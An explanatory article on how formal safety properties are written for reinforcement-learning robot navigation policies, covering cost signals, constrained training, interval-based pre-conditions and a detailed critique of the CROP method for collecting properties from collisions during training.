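# Formal safety specifications for reinforcement learning agents derived from unsafe behaviour

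## What is a safety property of a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to collect higher scores in future. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions, so the agent's safety is harder to vouch for. In a hand-coded robot controller, an engineer can find the line that stops the robot in front of a wall, but a trained network contains no such line. Its behaviour depends on all its numerical weights at once, and nobody chose those weights individually.

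A safety property is a formal rule about the behaviour of a trained policy network. It has the form "for every input in this region, the network must not choose this action". Because the rule has an exact mathematical meaning, a computer can check a given network against it. Designers often write such a rule after a failure. When an agent's action leads to harm, they forbid that action in the same situation and in every situation close to it. Most of the direct experiments on these rules concern small wheeled robots that must not bump into things, so one of these robots will serve as the running example.

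### The robot and its training

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained neural networks to drive the Turtlebot 3, an inexpensive wheeled robot common in research. The task is mapless navigation, in which the robot must reach a target in an arena with obstacles without having a map. Seven lidar sensors each measure the distance to the nearest object along a laser beam, up to one metre. The beams are 30 degrees apart and cover the half-circle in front of the robot. The networks also receive the distance and direction to the target.

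These nine numbers are the *observation*. The *state*, strictly speaking, is the whole situation, including the box behind the robot that no beam reaches. Papers on safety properties mostly use "state" for both, and the distinction doesn't affect what the network computes, because it receives only the observation. The distinction matters once obstacles move, because two situations can then produce the same nine readings but require different actions.

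A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on an observation, and the *policy network* is the neural network that implements it. The Turtlebot's policy network is tiny, with nine inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and three outputs. Each output is the score for one action: move forward, turn left on the spot or turn right on the spot. The robot takes the highest-scoring action, its sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats.

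At each step the agent also receives a *reward*. Amir and colleagues used

$$r_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the target at step $t$. A step that brings the robot 0.05 closer earns 0.149, and a turn on the spot loses 0.001. Reaching the target brings an extra 1 and a collision takes 1 away. Training searches for weights that make the expected total as large as possible:

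$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot performs badly at first. Over many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour choices that led to higher total rewards.

Amir and colleagues selected 780 robot-control networks with success rates of at least 96 per cent in training. They then used a solver to search a whole region of inputs for bad decisions. For 752 of the networks, it found at least one set of sensor readings for which the network drives the robot forward even though an obstacle is just ahead and there is room to turn. The solver returns the input that causes the bad decision, so the defect is certain, but the result does not show how often a real robot would encounter that input.

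### Unsafe actions and the cost signal

An *unsafe state-action pair* is a state and an action that leads or can lead to harm, such as a collision, when taken in that state. For example, a robot can safely drive forward in open space or turn when it is in front of a wall, but driving forward in front of the wall can cause a collision.

During training, the environment can flag such events with a *cost signal*, a second number alongside the reward. In the robot papers, the cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ in state $s$ makes the robot hit something, and 0 otherwise. Costs can also be graded, as in *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning. One of its costs grows as the agent moves deeper into a hazard, and another grows with height above a limit. Its costs for speeding, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving the permitted area are either 0 or 1.

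*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers settle for a cost of 0 or 1 because grading danger by hand, like designing a good reward, is difficult. It also points out that this simple signal leaves out information about similar situations. Suppose the robot drives forward with its front sensor at 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, and hits a wall. The environment returns a cost of 1 for that state and action, but gives no information about driving forward at a reading of 0.03 or 0.05, or towards the same wall with the target on the other side, although each would end just as badly. To learn about those cases from the cost alone, the agent has to hit more walls, which is an awkward way to pursue safety and expensive on a real robot.

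The problem shows up in the *cost critic*, a second network that many algorithms train to predict how much cost will follow from each state and action. The critic's only evidence of danger comes from the steps where the cost was 1. Neural networks generalise, so a single collision also changes the critic's predictions for similar inputs, but nobody specifies how far that influence reaches or whether it reaches the right inputs.

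Later work supports this diagnosis and makes it more precise. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed log of past runs. Its main theorem shows that when a cost arrives only at the moment of failure, spreading it over the steps that led to the failure leaves the best policy unchanged. The sparse cost is therefore a sound objective, but it is hard to learn from because the critic gets too few non-zero values to estimate the cost of earlier states. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) identify underestimated cost values as a key factor in the violations that agents commit during training. Their method stores unsafe states and adds an artificial cost when the agent returns to those regions, which is similar to defining a neighbourhood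 around a known failure.

There are two usual ways to train with a cost signal. The simpler one is a *cost penalty*, which subtracts the cost, or some multiple of it, from the reward. The Turtlebot's −1 for a collision is a penalty of this kind, and it did not prevent the 752 defective networks. *Constrained training* keeps the two quantities apart. Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of costs and let the designer set a budget $d$; the task is then

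$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Most algorithms turn this into a single objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost is penalised. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the agent exceeds its cost budget. This increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour relative to the reward for progress. The framework goes back to Eitan Altman's work on constrained Markov decision processes in the 1990s and is still standard. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, starts from the same two-part objective.

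The budget is hard to set. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) notes that an arbitrarily small one can produce policies that fail the task. Among fixed obstacles, for example, a robot can avoid every collision by staying still. A looser budget permits some collisions. If $d$ is 0.1, ignoring the discount, an agent that crashes once in every ten runs meets the constraint. Even a budget of zero covers only the situations the agent gets into while acting in that environment, because the constraint limits an average over experience. A safety property covers every input in a region, including inputs the agent has never met.

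### The rule in words and symbols

A safety property has two parts. The *pre-condition* is the region of inputs to which the rule applies. The *post-condition* is what the rule demands of the network's output in that region. Write $f(x)$ for the list of scores that the network produces on input $x$, with $f_i(x)$ the score of action $i$; let $X$ be the pre-condition and $k$ the forbidden action. The property is

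$$\text{for all } x \in X: \quad f_k(x) < \max_{i \ne k} f_i(x).$$

For every input in $X$, at least one other action must score strictly higher than the forbidden action, so a tie for the highest score counts as a violation.

The region $X$ is usually a box, with one interval for each input. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for a robot with five lidar sensors instead of seven:

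| Input | Interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Front sensor | 0 to 0.05 | obstacle directly ahead |
| The two beside it | 0.03 to 0.08 | obstacle there as well |
| The two outermost | 0.95 to 1 | both sides clear |
| Distance and direction of the target | −1 to 1 | anywhere |

The post-condition is that the network must not choose forward, but it may choose either left or right. Because of the last row, one property covers the same wall for every position of the target, whereas the cost signal would have needed a separate collision for each. When the region is built around one known unsafe state $s$, the simplest box contains every input that differs from $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. This box is the *neighbourhood* of $s$, and choosing $\varepsilon$ requires knowledge of the robot.

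Several properties can apply to the same input, each forbidding an action. If together they forbid every action, no network can satisfy them all, because some action always has the highest score or ties for it. Amir and colleagues avoid this in their collision rules by requiring readings that leave the robot room to turn, which are the clear sides in the table.

Any box of this kind contains infinitely many points, and a violation at one of them is enough to break the property. A solver that covers all of $X$ can prove the property or produce a counterexample. Running the network on a random sample from $X$ estimates how much of the region violates the property, but even a sample with no violations leaves the other points unchecked. Watching the robot drive provides a different kind of evidence, since it covers only the inputs the robot encounters.

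The same letters mean different things in different papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes a property as "if $x \in X$ then $f(x) \in Y$", where $Y$ is the set of allowed outputs. Amir and colleagues usually write the post-condition to describe unwanted outputs, so a solver's answer of "satisfiable" means that some input meeting the pre-condition produces one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses $Y$ for unsafe outputs in its general definition and for the safe condition in its navigation example. From here on, $X$ is always the pre-condition, $k$ is the forbidden action, and $Y$ is the set of allowed outputs, meaning all lists of scores in which action $k$ does not score highest.

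The two robot papers of 2023 both print the inequality as $y_k < y_i$ for every other action $i$, which taken literally requires the forbidden action $k$ to score *lowest*. If forward is forbidden and the scores are 2 for forward, 3 for left and 1 for right, the robot turns left and nothing bad happens, yet the inequality fails because 2 is not below 1. The algorithm that Marchesini and colleagues use to count violations flags an input only where the forbidden action scores highest. That is surely what they intended, and the definition above follows it.

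Requiring that an unsafe action never has the highest output prevents that action only if the agent always takes its top-ranked action. Some training algorithms produce a network whose outputs are probabilities, and during training the agent samples its actions from them in order to explore. An unsafe action ranked second with a probability of 0.3 satisfies the post-condition, but an agent that samples would still take it three times in ten. Marzari and colleagues therefore check such agents with the randomness switched off, so that the robot always takes the top-ranked action, and their result applies only to a robot that runs in the same way.

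Checking a property of this form is a *one-step check*, which determines whether the network picks a forbidden action for any input in $X$, without a model of what happens next. A *trajectory check* determines whether the agent can reach an unsafe state by acting repeatedly in its environment. It needs a description of how the environment responds, but it can expose a robot that makes no forbidden move until it reaches a position where every move is unsafe.

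## How do designers write a property around a known unsafe action?

To write a property by hand, a designer starts with one unsafe action in one state and extends that state to a region. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) still builds properties from a state and an action, but measures risk over a portion of the state space instead of at single points. The designer has to decide how far the region should extend and in which directions.

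Marchesini and colleagues published a compact example for a Turtlebot with 11 distance readings and two inputs for the target's distance and heading. The designer first describes the unsafe situation in words: there is an obstacle close in front. Next comes the forbidden action, which is driving forward, number 4 in this robot's list of actions. Then each of the 13 inputs gets an interval, and the last part states what the network must not do:

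$$x_5 \in [0,\,0.05], \quad x_0,\dots,x_4,\,x_6,\dots,x_{10} \in [0,\,1], \quad x_{11},\,x_{12} \in [-1,\,1] \;\Longrightarrow\; a \neq 4.$$

The property restricts only the front reading $x_5$. The other ten distance readings and the two target inputs may take any value on their scales. Two companion properties forbid turning left when an obstacle is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right.

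Which action a property should forbid depends on how the robot moves. The robot used by Amir and colleagues turns on the spot, so a turn can't cause a collision, and all three of their collision properties forbid driving forward. One covers an obstacle straight ahead, and the other two cover an obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right, which the robot's body would still hit if it drove forward. Marchesini and colleagues use actions that set both a turning speed and a forward speed. Their robot can hit something at its side because it moves forward while turning, so an obstacle on the left rules out "left".

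Designers also have a choice in how they write the output condition. Amir and colleagues count a violation only when the score for "forward" beats the alternatives by a margin. They trained networks with three algorithms whose scores lie on different scales, so they set a separate margin for each, at 0.042, 1.904 and 4.821. For each algorithm, three quarters of the decisions they sampled from ordinary runs had a gap between the best and second-best action that was smaller than the margin. Separate margins make the comparison between algorithms fairer, but requiring a margin makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. In the 28 networks where the solver found no collision, it ruled out only violations that met the margin. A robot that always takes the top-ranked action would still hit the wall if "forward" ranked first by less than that.

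### The size of the dangerous interval

The 0.05 in the front interval comes from a measurement by Marchesini and colleagues, who found that the robot needs a normalised distance of at least 0.05 to turn away from an obstacle in front of it at full speed. At shorter distances, it is too late to correct a decision to drive forward.

Amir and colleagues give enough detail to reconstruct a threshold of this kind. Their lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so the body itself takes up the first 0.135 metres of every reading. One forward step covers 0.05 metres. Let $b$ be the distance from the sensor to the edge of the body, $s$ the distance the robot travels before it can do something else, and $R$ the range that the designer maps to 1. The upper end of the dangerous interval is then

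$$u = \frac{b + s}{R} = \frac{0.135 + 0.05}{1} = 0.185.$$

This matches what they describe as the shortest distance at which the robot can step forward and still avoid a collision when it rotates. Their front interval is therefore 0.135 to 0.185, and a robot that breaks the rule collides within two steps. For a heavier machine that cannot stop immediately, $s$ would also need to include the braking distance, which grows roughly with the square of the speed.

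A threshold is meaningless without its scale. On the one-metre scale of Amir and colleagues, a reading of 0.05 would lie inside the robot. If a designer normalised by the sensor's full range of 3.5 metres, 0.05 would be 17.5 centimetres, close to Amir and colleagues' 18.5 centimetres. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021) defines five properties for a similar task and counts an obstacle as "near" when the reading is below 0.25. None of these numbers is wrong in itself, but copying one from paper to paper would be a mistake. Even the same robot would need a new threshold if its top speed were higher.

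A region around a state can also represent sensor noise. In the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, the example property is a small box around one state with an obstacle ahead, used to check whether the robot would still avoid driving forward if its readings were slightly off. There, ε should be based on the sensor's accuracy. In the Turtlebot property, ε is based on the robot's speed, because the box is meant to cover the different positions from which the same action would cause harm. Papers use the same notation for both, but a box wide enough for noise may be far too small for stopping distance.

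### Inputs that do not matter

Suppose a robot hits a wall when its front reading is 0.04, its left reading is 0.6 and its target heading is 0.3. The simplest neighbourhood uses the same ε for every input. With ε = 0.05, the property covers left readings from 0.55 to 0.65 and headings from 0.25 to 0.35. If someone moves a chair on the left or puts the target behind the robot, the property no longer applies, even though the wall hasn't moved.

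Designers can test an input by changing it alone and checking whether the forbidden action would still do harm. If it would at every value, they give the input its full range. The target inputs pass this test, and so do the side readings if the only harm considered is a collision from driving forward.

Amir and colleagues require all other distance readings to be at least 0.2, because their rules apply only where the robot has room to turn. They also require the target to be at least 0.2 away, which excludes cases where the robot could reach it in a single step. The target can be in any direction.

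The five-sensor property tabulated earlier, from the 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues, is much stricter because its narrow intervals for all five beams fit only a broad obstacle with clear sides. A thin pole directly ahead, with readings of 0.6 on the neighbouring beams, falls outside the region, although the robot would still hit it.

The 11-sensor property restricts one input to a twentieth of its range, so it covers 5 per cent of the input space. The five-sensor version restricts five inputs to a twentieth each and covers $0.05^5$, or about three ten-millionths. The first property therefore covers 160,000 times as much of the input space as the second, although the two read almost identically in English. These volumes do not measure how often such readings occur, since neighbouring beams tend to hit the same wall and real rooms do not produce readings at random.

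Marchesini and colleagues tested whether the widths matter in training. They subtracted a violation penalty from the reward, proportional to the estimated share of the pre-condition where the network picks the forbidden action. One version used a constant ε for all inputs; the other used a separate width for each input and covered every possible target position. Both were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in an arena with stationary obstacles that the robot could pass through, incurring a cost. The input-specific widths performed better, but the constant ε still outperformed PPO with an ordinary cost penalty.

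Their explanation is that a wide target interval lets the agent learn about the unsafe action for targets in general, instead of relearning it for each one. This is plausible, but the comparison consists of training curves from one simulated task, so it supports the ranking better than any particular size of advantage. The result for the constant ε is perhaps more practical, because a designer who doesn't know which inputs matter can start with a crude box and may still gain something over the cost signal alone.

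### Regions that are too small or too large

A region that is too small leaves dangerous states that no property covers. According to Marzari and colleagues (2023), earlier work typically used only three to five high-level, hand-written properties. Marchesini and colleagues counted how many properties applied when their robot got into an unsafe state, and with only the hand-written ones the average was below one. So in some of those states no property applied, and a network could have satisfied every property and still made the same mistake there.

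Some of the gaps are easy to see in hindsight. A rule that covers only the front beam misses an obstacle 30 degrees to one side, so Amir and colleagues wrote separate properties for that case. When Marzari and colleagues introduced moving obstacles, they had to extend the lidar to a full circle and add properties for the area behind the robot. Designers have to think of such gaps before they can close them by hand, which is a large part of the case for generating properties automatically from failures.

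Making every region generous would rule out safe actions too. If a designer raised the limit in the Turtlebot's front-collision property from 0.185 to 0.5, the rule would forbid safe forward steps, and a penalty based on it would train the robot to avoid passages it could use. Even without such a rule, some networks are much more cautious than others. Amir and colleagues found that only two of their 780 networks passed all six of their checks, three for collisions and three for endless turning. One of the two may move forward once an obstacle dead ahead is slightly more than 0.42 metres away, whereas the other never does so below 0.88 metres. A robot as cautious as the second takes longer routes and may fail to reach a target that is close to an obstacle.

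They measured the network's caution by reversing the usual query. The pre-condition describes an open path, and the solver searches for an input that satisfies it and makes the network drive forward. By varying the limit on the front reading, they found the shortest distance at which the network will advance. A designer who writes only prohibitions would miss excessive caution, because the most cautious network satisfies all of them.

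Making the region too wide does no harm if the network passes verification, because a proof over a large region also holds for every smaller region inside it. If the network fails, the counterexample may lie in a harmless part of the region or be an input that no robot could receive, so someone has to examine it and decide whether the network or the property is at fault. Amir and colleagues exclude some impossible inputs by starting their front interval at 0.135 instead of 0, because the sensor cannot report an obstacle inside the robot's own body.

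### More than one forbidden action, or none that is safe

In a corner, driving forward and turning left may both be unsafe. The designer can write one property for each, and both apply wherever their regions overlap. Let $K$ be the set of forbidden actions. Satisfying all the separate properties at an input $x$ is the same as satisfying the single condition

$$\max_{k \in K} f_k(x) < \max_{i \notin K} f_i(x),$$

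because if no forbidden action has the highest score, an allowed one must have it. Splitting the rule up therefore loses nothing, provided that the designer has found all the forbidden actions.

A rule built from a single failure forbids only the action that failed. If the robot drove forward into the corner, the rule forbids "forward", but a network that turns left into the other wall still satisfies it. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the properties they generate from failures, and they keep the hand-written ones partly for that reason. They also found that more properties applied in an unsafe state as training went on. They think the agent had learned to avoid the simple cases, and the unsafe states it still reached were rare situations where several actions were wrong.

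A rule about the next action cannot help in a state where every action is unsafe. Amir and colleagues keep such states out of their regions by requiring a minimum of 0.2 on the other beams. Marchesini and colleagues leave those readings free, so their regions include a robot with obstacles on three sides, where their rules together exclude going forward, left and right. Whether a permitted choice remains depends on the robot's list of actions. The robot in the 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues can stand still, which is safe among fixed obstacles but not if something is rolling towards it. Excluding states with no safe action makes a property satisfiable, but those states are still dangerous and the agent has to avoid them.

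### Continuous actions

Writing a property around an unsafe action is simpler when the robot picks from a short list of actions. The Turtlebot's motors accept any forward and turning speed, but Amir and colleagues limited the robot to a 5-centimetre step and two 30-degree turns, partly because the resulting networks are easier to verify. When the network outputs the speed itself, a rule against one exact value is almost useless. If a speed of 0.42 caused a crash, 0.4201 would satisfy the rule and cause the same crash.

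The forbidden action therefore needs a neighbourhood of its own. Let $f(x)$ now be the action that the network outputs, $u$ the action that failed, and $B(u)$ a set of actions similar to $u$. The condition becomes

$$\text{for all } x \in X: \quad f(x) \notin B(u).$$

Marchesini and colleagues did this for a simulated drone because they considered its properties too hard to write by hand. They took a box of size 0.05 around each state in which the drone had failed, and forbade actions that matched the failed one up to decimal precision. The advantage of this method is that it requires no knowledge of how a drone flies. But an action can be dangerous without being similar to the failed one. If too much thrust caused the crash, even more thrust would be worse, yet a property that forbids only values near the failed one permits it.

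A rule based on the robot's physics could cover the whole dangerous range. For a wheeled robot, with $b$ and $R$ as before, the gap between its body and the obstacle ahead is $R\,x_{\text{front}} - b$. If the robot drives at speed $v$ for a time $\Delta t$ before its next decision, it covers a distance of $v\,\Delta t$. A designer could therefore count a decision as unsafe if

$$R\,x_{\text{front}} - b < v\,\Delta t,$$

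where $v$ is the network's speed output. Take the Turtlebot's 0.135 metres for $b$, a range of one metre and, say, one decision per second. A front reading of 0.165 then leaves a gap of 0.03 metres, so any speed above 0.03 metres per second is unsafe and anything slower is acceptable. The allowed outputs now change with the input, and the designer no longer has to choose one stopping distance for the worst case. The price is that the formula requires knowledge of the machine, which was the very thing missing for the drone.

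### Labelling every unsafe pair

In a small enough world, a designer can avoid intervals. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses a function $U(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ in state $s$ has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step, and 0 otherwise. One of its environments is Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. A designer writes a rule such as "next to a hole, do not step towards it", and a program applies it to every square and move, so nobody has to label the squares one by one.

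This directly gives the set of safe actions for each state. On a square with one hole to the right and another below, the agent may go up or left. The designer doesn't need a second property for the second hole or have to choose an ε. Anisimov and colleagues must still assume that every such state has at least one safe action, so the corner where no action is safe remains a problem.

Under their definition, the designer must know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. If the ice were slippery and a step could carry the agent sideways, walking past a hole would also count as unsafe, and the simple rule about stepping towards a hole would mislabel it. They justify the approach by saying that engineers can often name the forbidden pairs without knowing the environment's dynamics, which is therefore only partly true.

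The Turtlebot property is a similar rule, under which "forward" is unsafe if the front reading is at most 0.05. Anisimov and colleagues, however, apply their rule by listing every state in which some action is unsafe, which requires a finite number of states and actions. A four-by-four lake has 16 squares and four moves, so there are at most 64 state-action pairs. With the Turtlebot's 13 inputs, even ten coarse levels per input would give $10^{13}$ combinations. The Turtlebot property uses a box because that list would be too long to write out, and because a box also covers the values between the levels.

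### Images and many-jointed bodies

Both kinds of rule need inputs whose individual values have a meaning. A lidar reading is a distance, so a designer can specify how close is dangerous. A camera image consists of thousands of brightness values, none of which corresponds to "wall ahead". Small intervals around the values of one image would cover slightly noisier copies of it, but not the same wall in different light or from a step further left. Intervals wide enough to include those would also include nearly every other image. Marchesini and colleagues consider image inputs conceptually feasible but in need of further research.

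Properties are also hard to write for legged robots. Each joint angle has a clear meaning, but whether a four-legged robot falls depends on the combined angles and speeds of many joints. A separate interval for each input cannot express that one knee angle is safe only together with certain others. Marzari and colleagues give quadrupeds as their example of machines for which writing properties by hand could be unfeasible. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that an agent with a learned model of its environment could use the model to work out the shape of the unsafe area. Without such a model, a designer can still draw a small box of fixed size around a recorded failure, as Marchesini and colleagues did for the drone, but has no physical reason to prefer one size to another.

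## How can properties be collected from failures during training?

A property can be built from just the state and action of a failure, and both are available during training whenever the cost signal is 1. Marchesini and colleagues use these failures to fill gaps between their hand-written rules. When the robot fails in a state outside every hand-written region, the training program draws a box of fixed size around that state and forbids the action the robot took there, so nobody has to work out why the action failed. The new property then counts towards the violation penalty like any other.

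This puts every failure under at least one property, but each property covers very little. Suppose the box extends 0.05 to either side of the failed state on every input. With the robot's 11 distance readings, and two target inputs whose scales are twice as long, the box takes up

$$0.1^{11} \times 0.05^{2} = 2.5 \times 10^{-14}$$

of the input space. The hand-written rule against driving into an obstacle ahead covers 0.05 of it, as much as two trillion of these boxes laid side by side. A robot doesn't need two trillion crashes to learn about walls, because real rooms produce only a small part of all possible readings and the network generalises to some extent. But the property itself stops applying as soon as the target moves or a reading on the far side changes.

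Marchesini and colleagues identified collecting and refining such properties as an open problem. Marzari and colleagues proposed a solution in the same year, 2023, called CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties), where "online" means "during training". CROP also draws a small box around each failure, but it merges boxes that seem to describe the same danger.

### How CROP works

Suppose the cost signal marks the state $s_t$ as unsafe because the robot has hit something. The decision that led there came one step earlier, so CROP uses the previous state $s_{t-1}$ and the action $a_{t-1}$ that the agent chose in it. For each input $x_i$ of that earlier state, the pre-condition gets the interval

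$$[x_i - \varepsilon,\; x_i],$$

and the post-condition forbids $a_{t-1}$. The box extends only downwards, which makes sense for a distance to an obstacle ahead. If driving forward from a reading of 0.05 ends in a collision, driving forward from 0.04 will too, whereas 0.06 might leave just enough room. Unlike the ε in a hand-written property, this one doesn't come from the robot's speed or size. Marzari and colleagues start with an arbitrarily small value and rely on merging to give the box its eventual shape.

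CROP then looks for a stored property that forbids the same action and resembles the new one. Sharing an action is not enough, because driving forward can be wrong in quite different situations, for example with a wall straight ahead or with a box off to one side. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the two pre-conditions, with $X_i$ and $X'_i$ their intervals for input $i$. CROP treats them as *not* similar if there is at least one input $i$ for which

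$$\bigl(X_i \subseteq \psi \ \text{ or } \ X'_i \subseteq \psi\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \operatorname{gap}(X_i, X'_i) > \beta.$$

The gap is the smallest distance between a point in one interval and a point in the other, so it is zero if they overlap. The danger interval ψ contains the readings that count as dangerously close, and is [0, 0.09] in Marzari and colleagues' example. A difference between two boxes therefore matters only for an input where at least one box has an obstacle close by. They set the threshold β to 0.1 as a compromise between the number of properties and the information these provide. In the example, one situation has an obstacle close on the far left and the other has open space there, with a gap of 0.86, so CROP keeps the two situations separate.

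If the boxes are similar, CROP replaces them with the smallest box that contains both. For each input, it takes the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds. At the start of the next episode (the next training run through the arena), CROP deletes every property it has collected. Marzari and colleagues do this because the list would otherwise grow too long where the robot collides often.

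### A worked example

This example uses a robot with three distance readings (left, front and right), leaves out the target inputs, and sets ε to 0.02, ψ to [0, 0.09] and β to 0.1. The robot drives forward and crashes twice in one episode, first from the readings (0.90, 0.05, 0.40) and later from (0.86, 0.06, 0.60).

| Reading | First box | Second box | Gap | Either inside ψ? | Merged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
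| Left | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.02 | no | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Front | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0 | yes | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Right | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.18 | no | 0.38 to 0.60 |

The right-hand readings are further apart than β allows, but neither lies inside the danger interval, so CROP ignores the difference. The front readings lie inside the danger interval and overlap. CROP therefore treats the two crashes as similar and merges their boxes.

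Each original box has a volume of $0.02^3 = 0.000008$. The merged box has a volume of $0.06 \times 0.03 \times 0.22 = 0.000396$, about 25 times that of the two originals together, so about 96 per cent of it lies outside both. The effect grows with the number of inputs. The robot in the CROP experiments has 23 inputs, and if a merge only doubled the width of every interval, the new box would have about four million times the combined volume of the two old ones. Almost all of the region that a merged property forbids is therefore extrapolated from a few crashes.

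In this example, forbidding "forward" in the other 96 per cent has a physical justification. Every point in the merged box has a front reading of at most 0.06, and the robot has already crashed from 0.06. A nearer wall is no safer, and open space on either side doesn't help a robot that drives straight ahead. The merge has kept the front interval narrow and widened the side intervals, as a designer who understood the task would have done. More crashes into the same sort of wall would widen the side intervals further. The target inputs, left out here, could widen in the same way if the crashes happened on the way to different targets.

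That argument relies on both crashes having the same cause, which the similarity rule doesn't check. Suppose the right-hand beam points only 30 degrees from the front, so an obstacle there also blocks the way. The robot crashes from (0.90, 0.05, 0.14) because of something ahead, and from (0.90, 0.14, 0.05) because of something to the right. In both the front and the right-hand reading, one box lies inside ψ, but the gap is only 0.07. CROP merges the boxes, and the front and right-hand intervals both become 0.03 to 0.14. In about a fifth of the merged box, all three readings are above 0.09, so by the designer's definition no obstacle is dangerously close. The robot has never crashed from there, and neither crash suggests that it would.

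A merge can also disable the safeguard for later merges. CROP would have kept a crash from (0.90, 0.80, 0.05) separate from the first of these two, because the gap between their front intervals is 0.73. But the merged front interval, 0.03 to 0.14, no longer fits inside ψ, and the new crash's front interval doesn't either. CROP therefore ignores the difference in front readings and merges all three. The resulting property forbids driving forward from (0.90, 0.80, 0.14), where the nearest obstacle is well outside the danger interval. CROP also merges any two boxes that never had a reading inside ψ, however far apart they are. A crash could produce such a box if a thin table leg stood between two beams, or if a moving obstacle was still some distance away one step before the impact.

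A simulator could settle some of these cases. The program could place the robot in situations from the merged box, make it take the forbidden action and count the collisions. The main obstacles are that many points in the box correspond to no possible room, and that different rooms can produce the same readings. Starting the robot in a collected region is feasible. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) describes doing so to give agents more practice where they have failed. CROP assumes, without such a test, that the whole merged box is dangerous. This is more acceptable for a training penalty than for a final specification. Penalising safe actions makes the robot a little too cautious, but the same error in a specification could lead an engineer to reject a good network.

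### Inputs that are not distances

The one-sided interval suits the reading that caused the crash but suits other readings less well, even those that are also distances. In the worked example, the first box covers left-hand readings from 0.88 to 0.90. A robot with slightly more space on its left, at 0.92, would hit the same wall, but the property wouldn't apply until a merge happened to raise the upper bound.

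For some inputs, CROP extends the interval in the wrong direction. A robot that also observes its own speed might crash at 0.70 because it couldn't brake in time. CROP would cover speeds from 0.68 to 0.70 but leave out 0.72, at which the crash would be worse. For target heading, neither direction is more dangerous. If the target was at 0.30 when the robot hit the wall, there is no reason to include 0.29 and exclude 0.31. A designer could choose a direction for each input, or extend the box both ways where the right direction is unclear, but the first option requires some of the task knowledge that automatic collection was meant to make unnecessary.

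The danger interval has a similar problem. As printed, the similarity rule runs over every input, including the two that describe the target, although the example leaves those out for simplicity. A heading of 0.05 would then lie inside [0, 0.09] and count as "close", although it only means that the target is almost straight ahead. Two crashes into the same wall, one with the target at 0.05 and the other with it at 0.50, would produce separate properties. Applying ψ to the distance readings alone would easily fix this, but CROP still depends on the designer to know which inputs measure danger, that low values are the dangerous ones, and roughly where danger begins. Marzari and colleagues say that similar considerations apply to other tasks, which is plausible for anything that navigates by distance, but it is hard to say what ψ would be for a four-legged robot.

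Moving obstacles cause another difficulty, because the cost signal marks a collision regardless of its cause. The robot in the CROP experiments can move forward, stand still, or turn either way with or without moving forward. If a cylinder rolls into the robot while it is standing still, CROP forbids standing still at those sensor readings. A stationary wall can produce the same readings, so the property also forbids standing still near the wall, even though doing so is safe.

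### The printed algorithm

CROP can't be reproduced by following its pseudo-code as written, because the program never stores any properties. Each episode starts with an empty list of properties. After a failure, the program generates a new property and loops over the stored ones, but the instruction to add the new property is inside that loop, which doesn't run when the list is empty.

The loop also considers only stored boxes that contain the state before the failure. In the worked example, the second crash lies outside the first box, so the program would never compare the two. When a stored box does contain the new state, the old and new boxes share at least that point. The gap is then zero for every input, so the test always returns "similar" and would never keep boxes separate.

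Marzari and colleagues report that CROP collected many properties, so their working code must differ from the printed version. The obvious fix is to compare a new box with every stored box that forbids the same action, merge it with a similar one if there is one, and otherwise add it to the list. The worked example and their own illustration of two situations that should stay separate both depend on this fix. It doesn't specify what to do when the new box is similar to several stored ones. Earlier merges affect later comparisons, as the three-crash example shows, so processing the same crashes in a different order can produce different properties.

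### What remains after training

CROP empties its list at every episode, so only the properties from the last episode remain at the end of training. An engineer who wants to check the finished network has to get properties from somewhere else. Marzari and colleagues checked their trained networks against five hand-written properties. They reasonably used a common set to compare training methods fairly, but this means that the collected properties were used in training and not in the final check.

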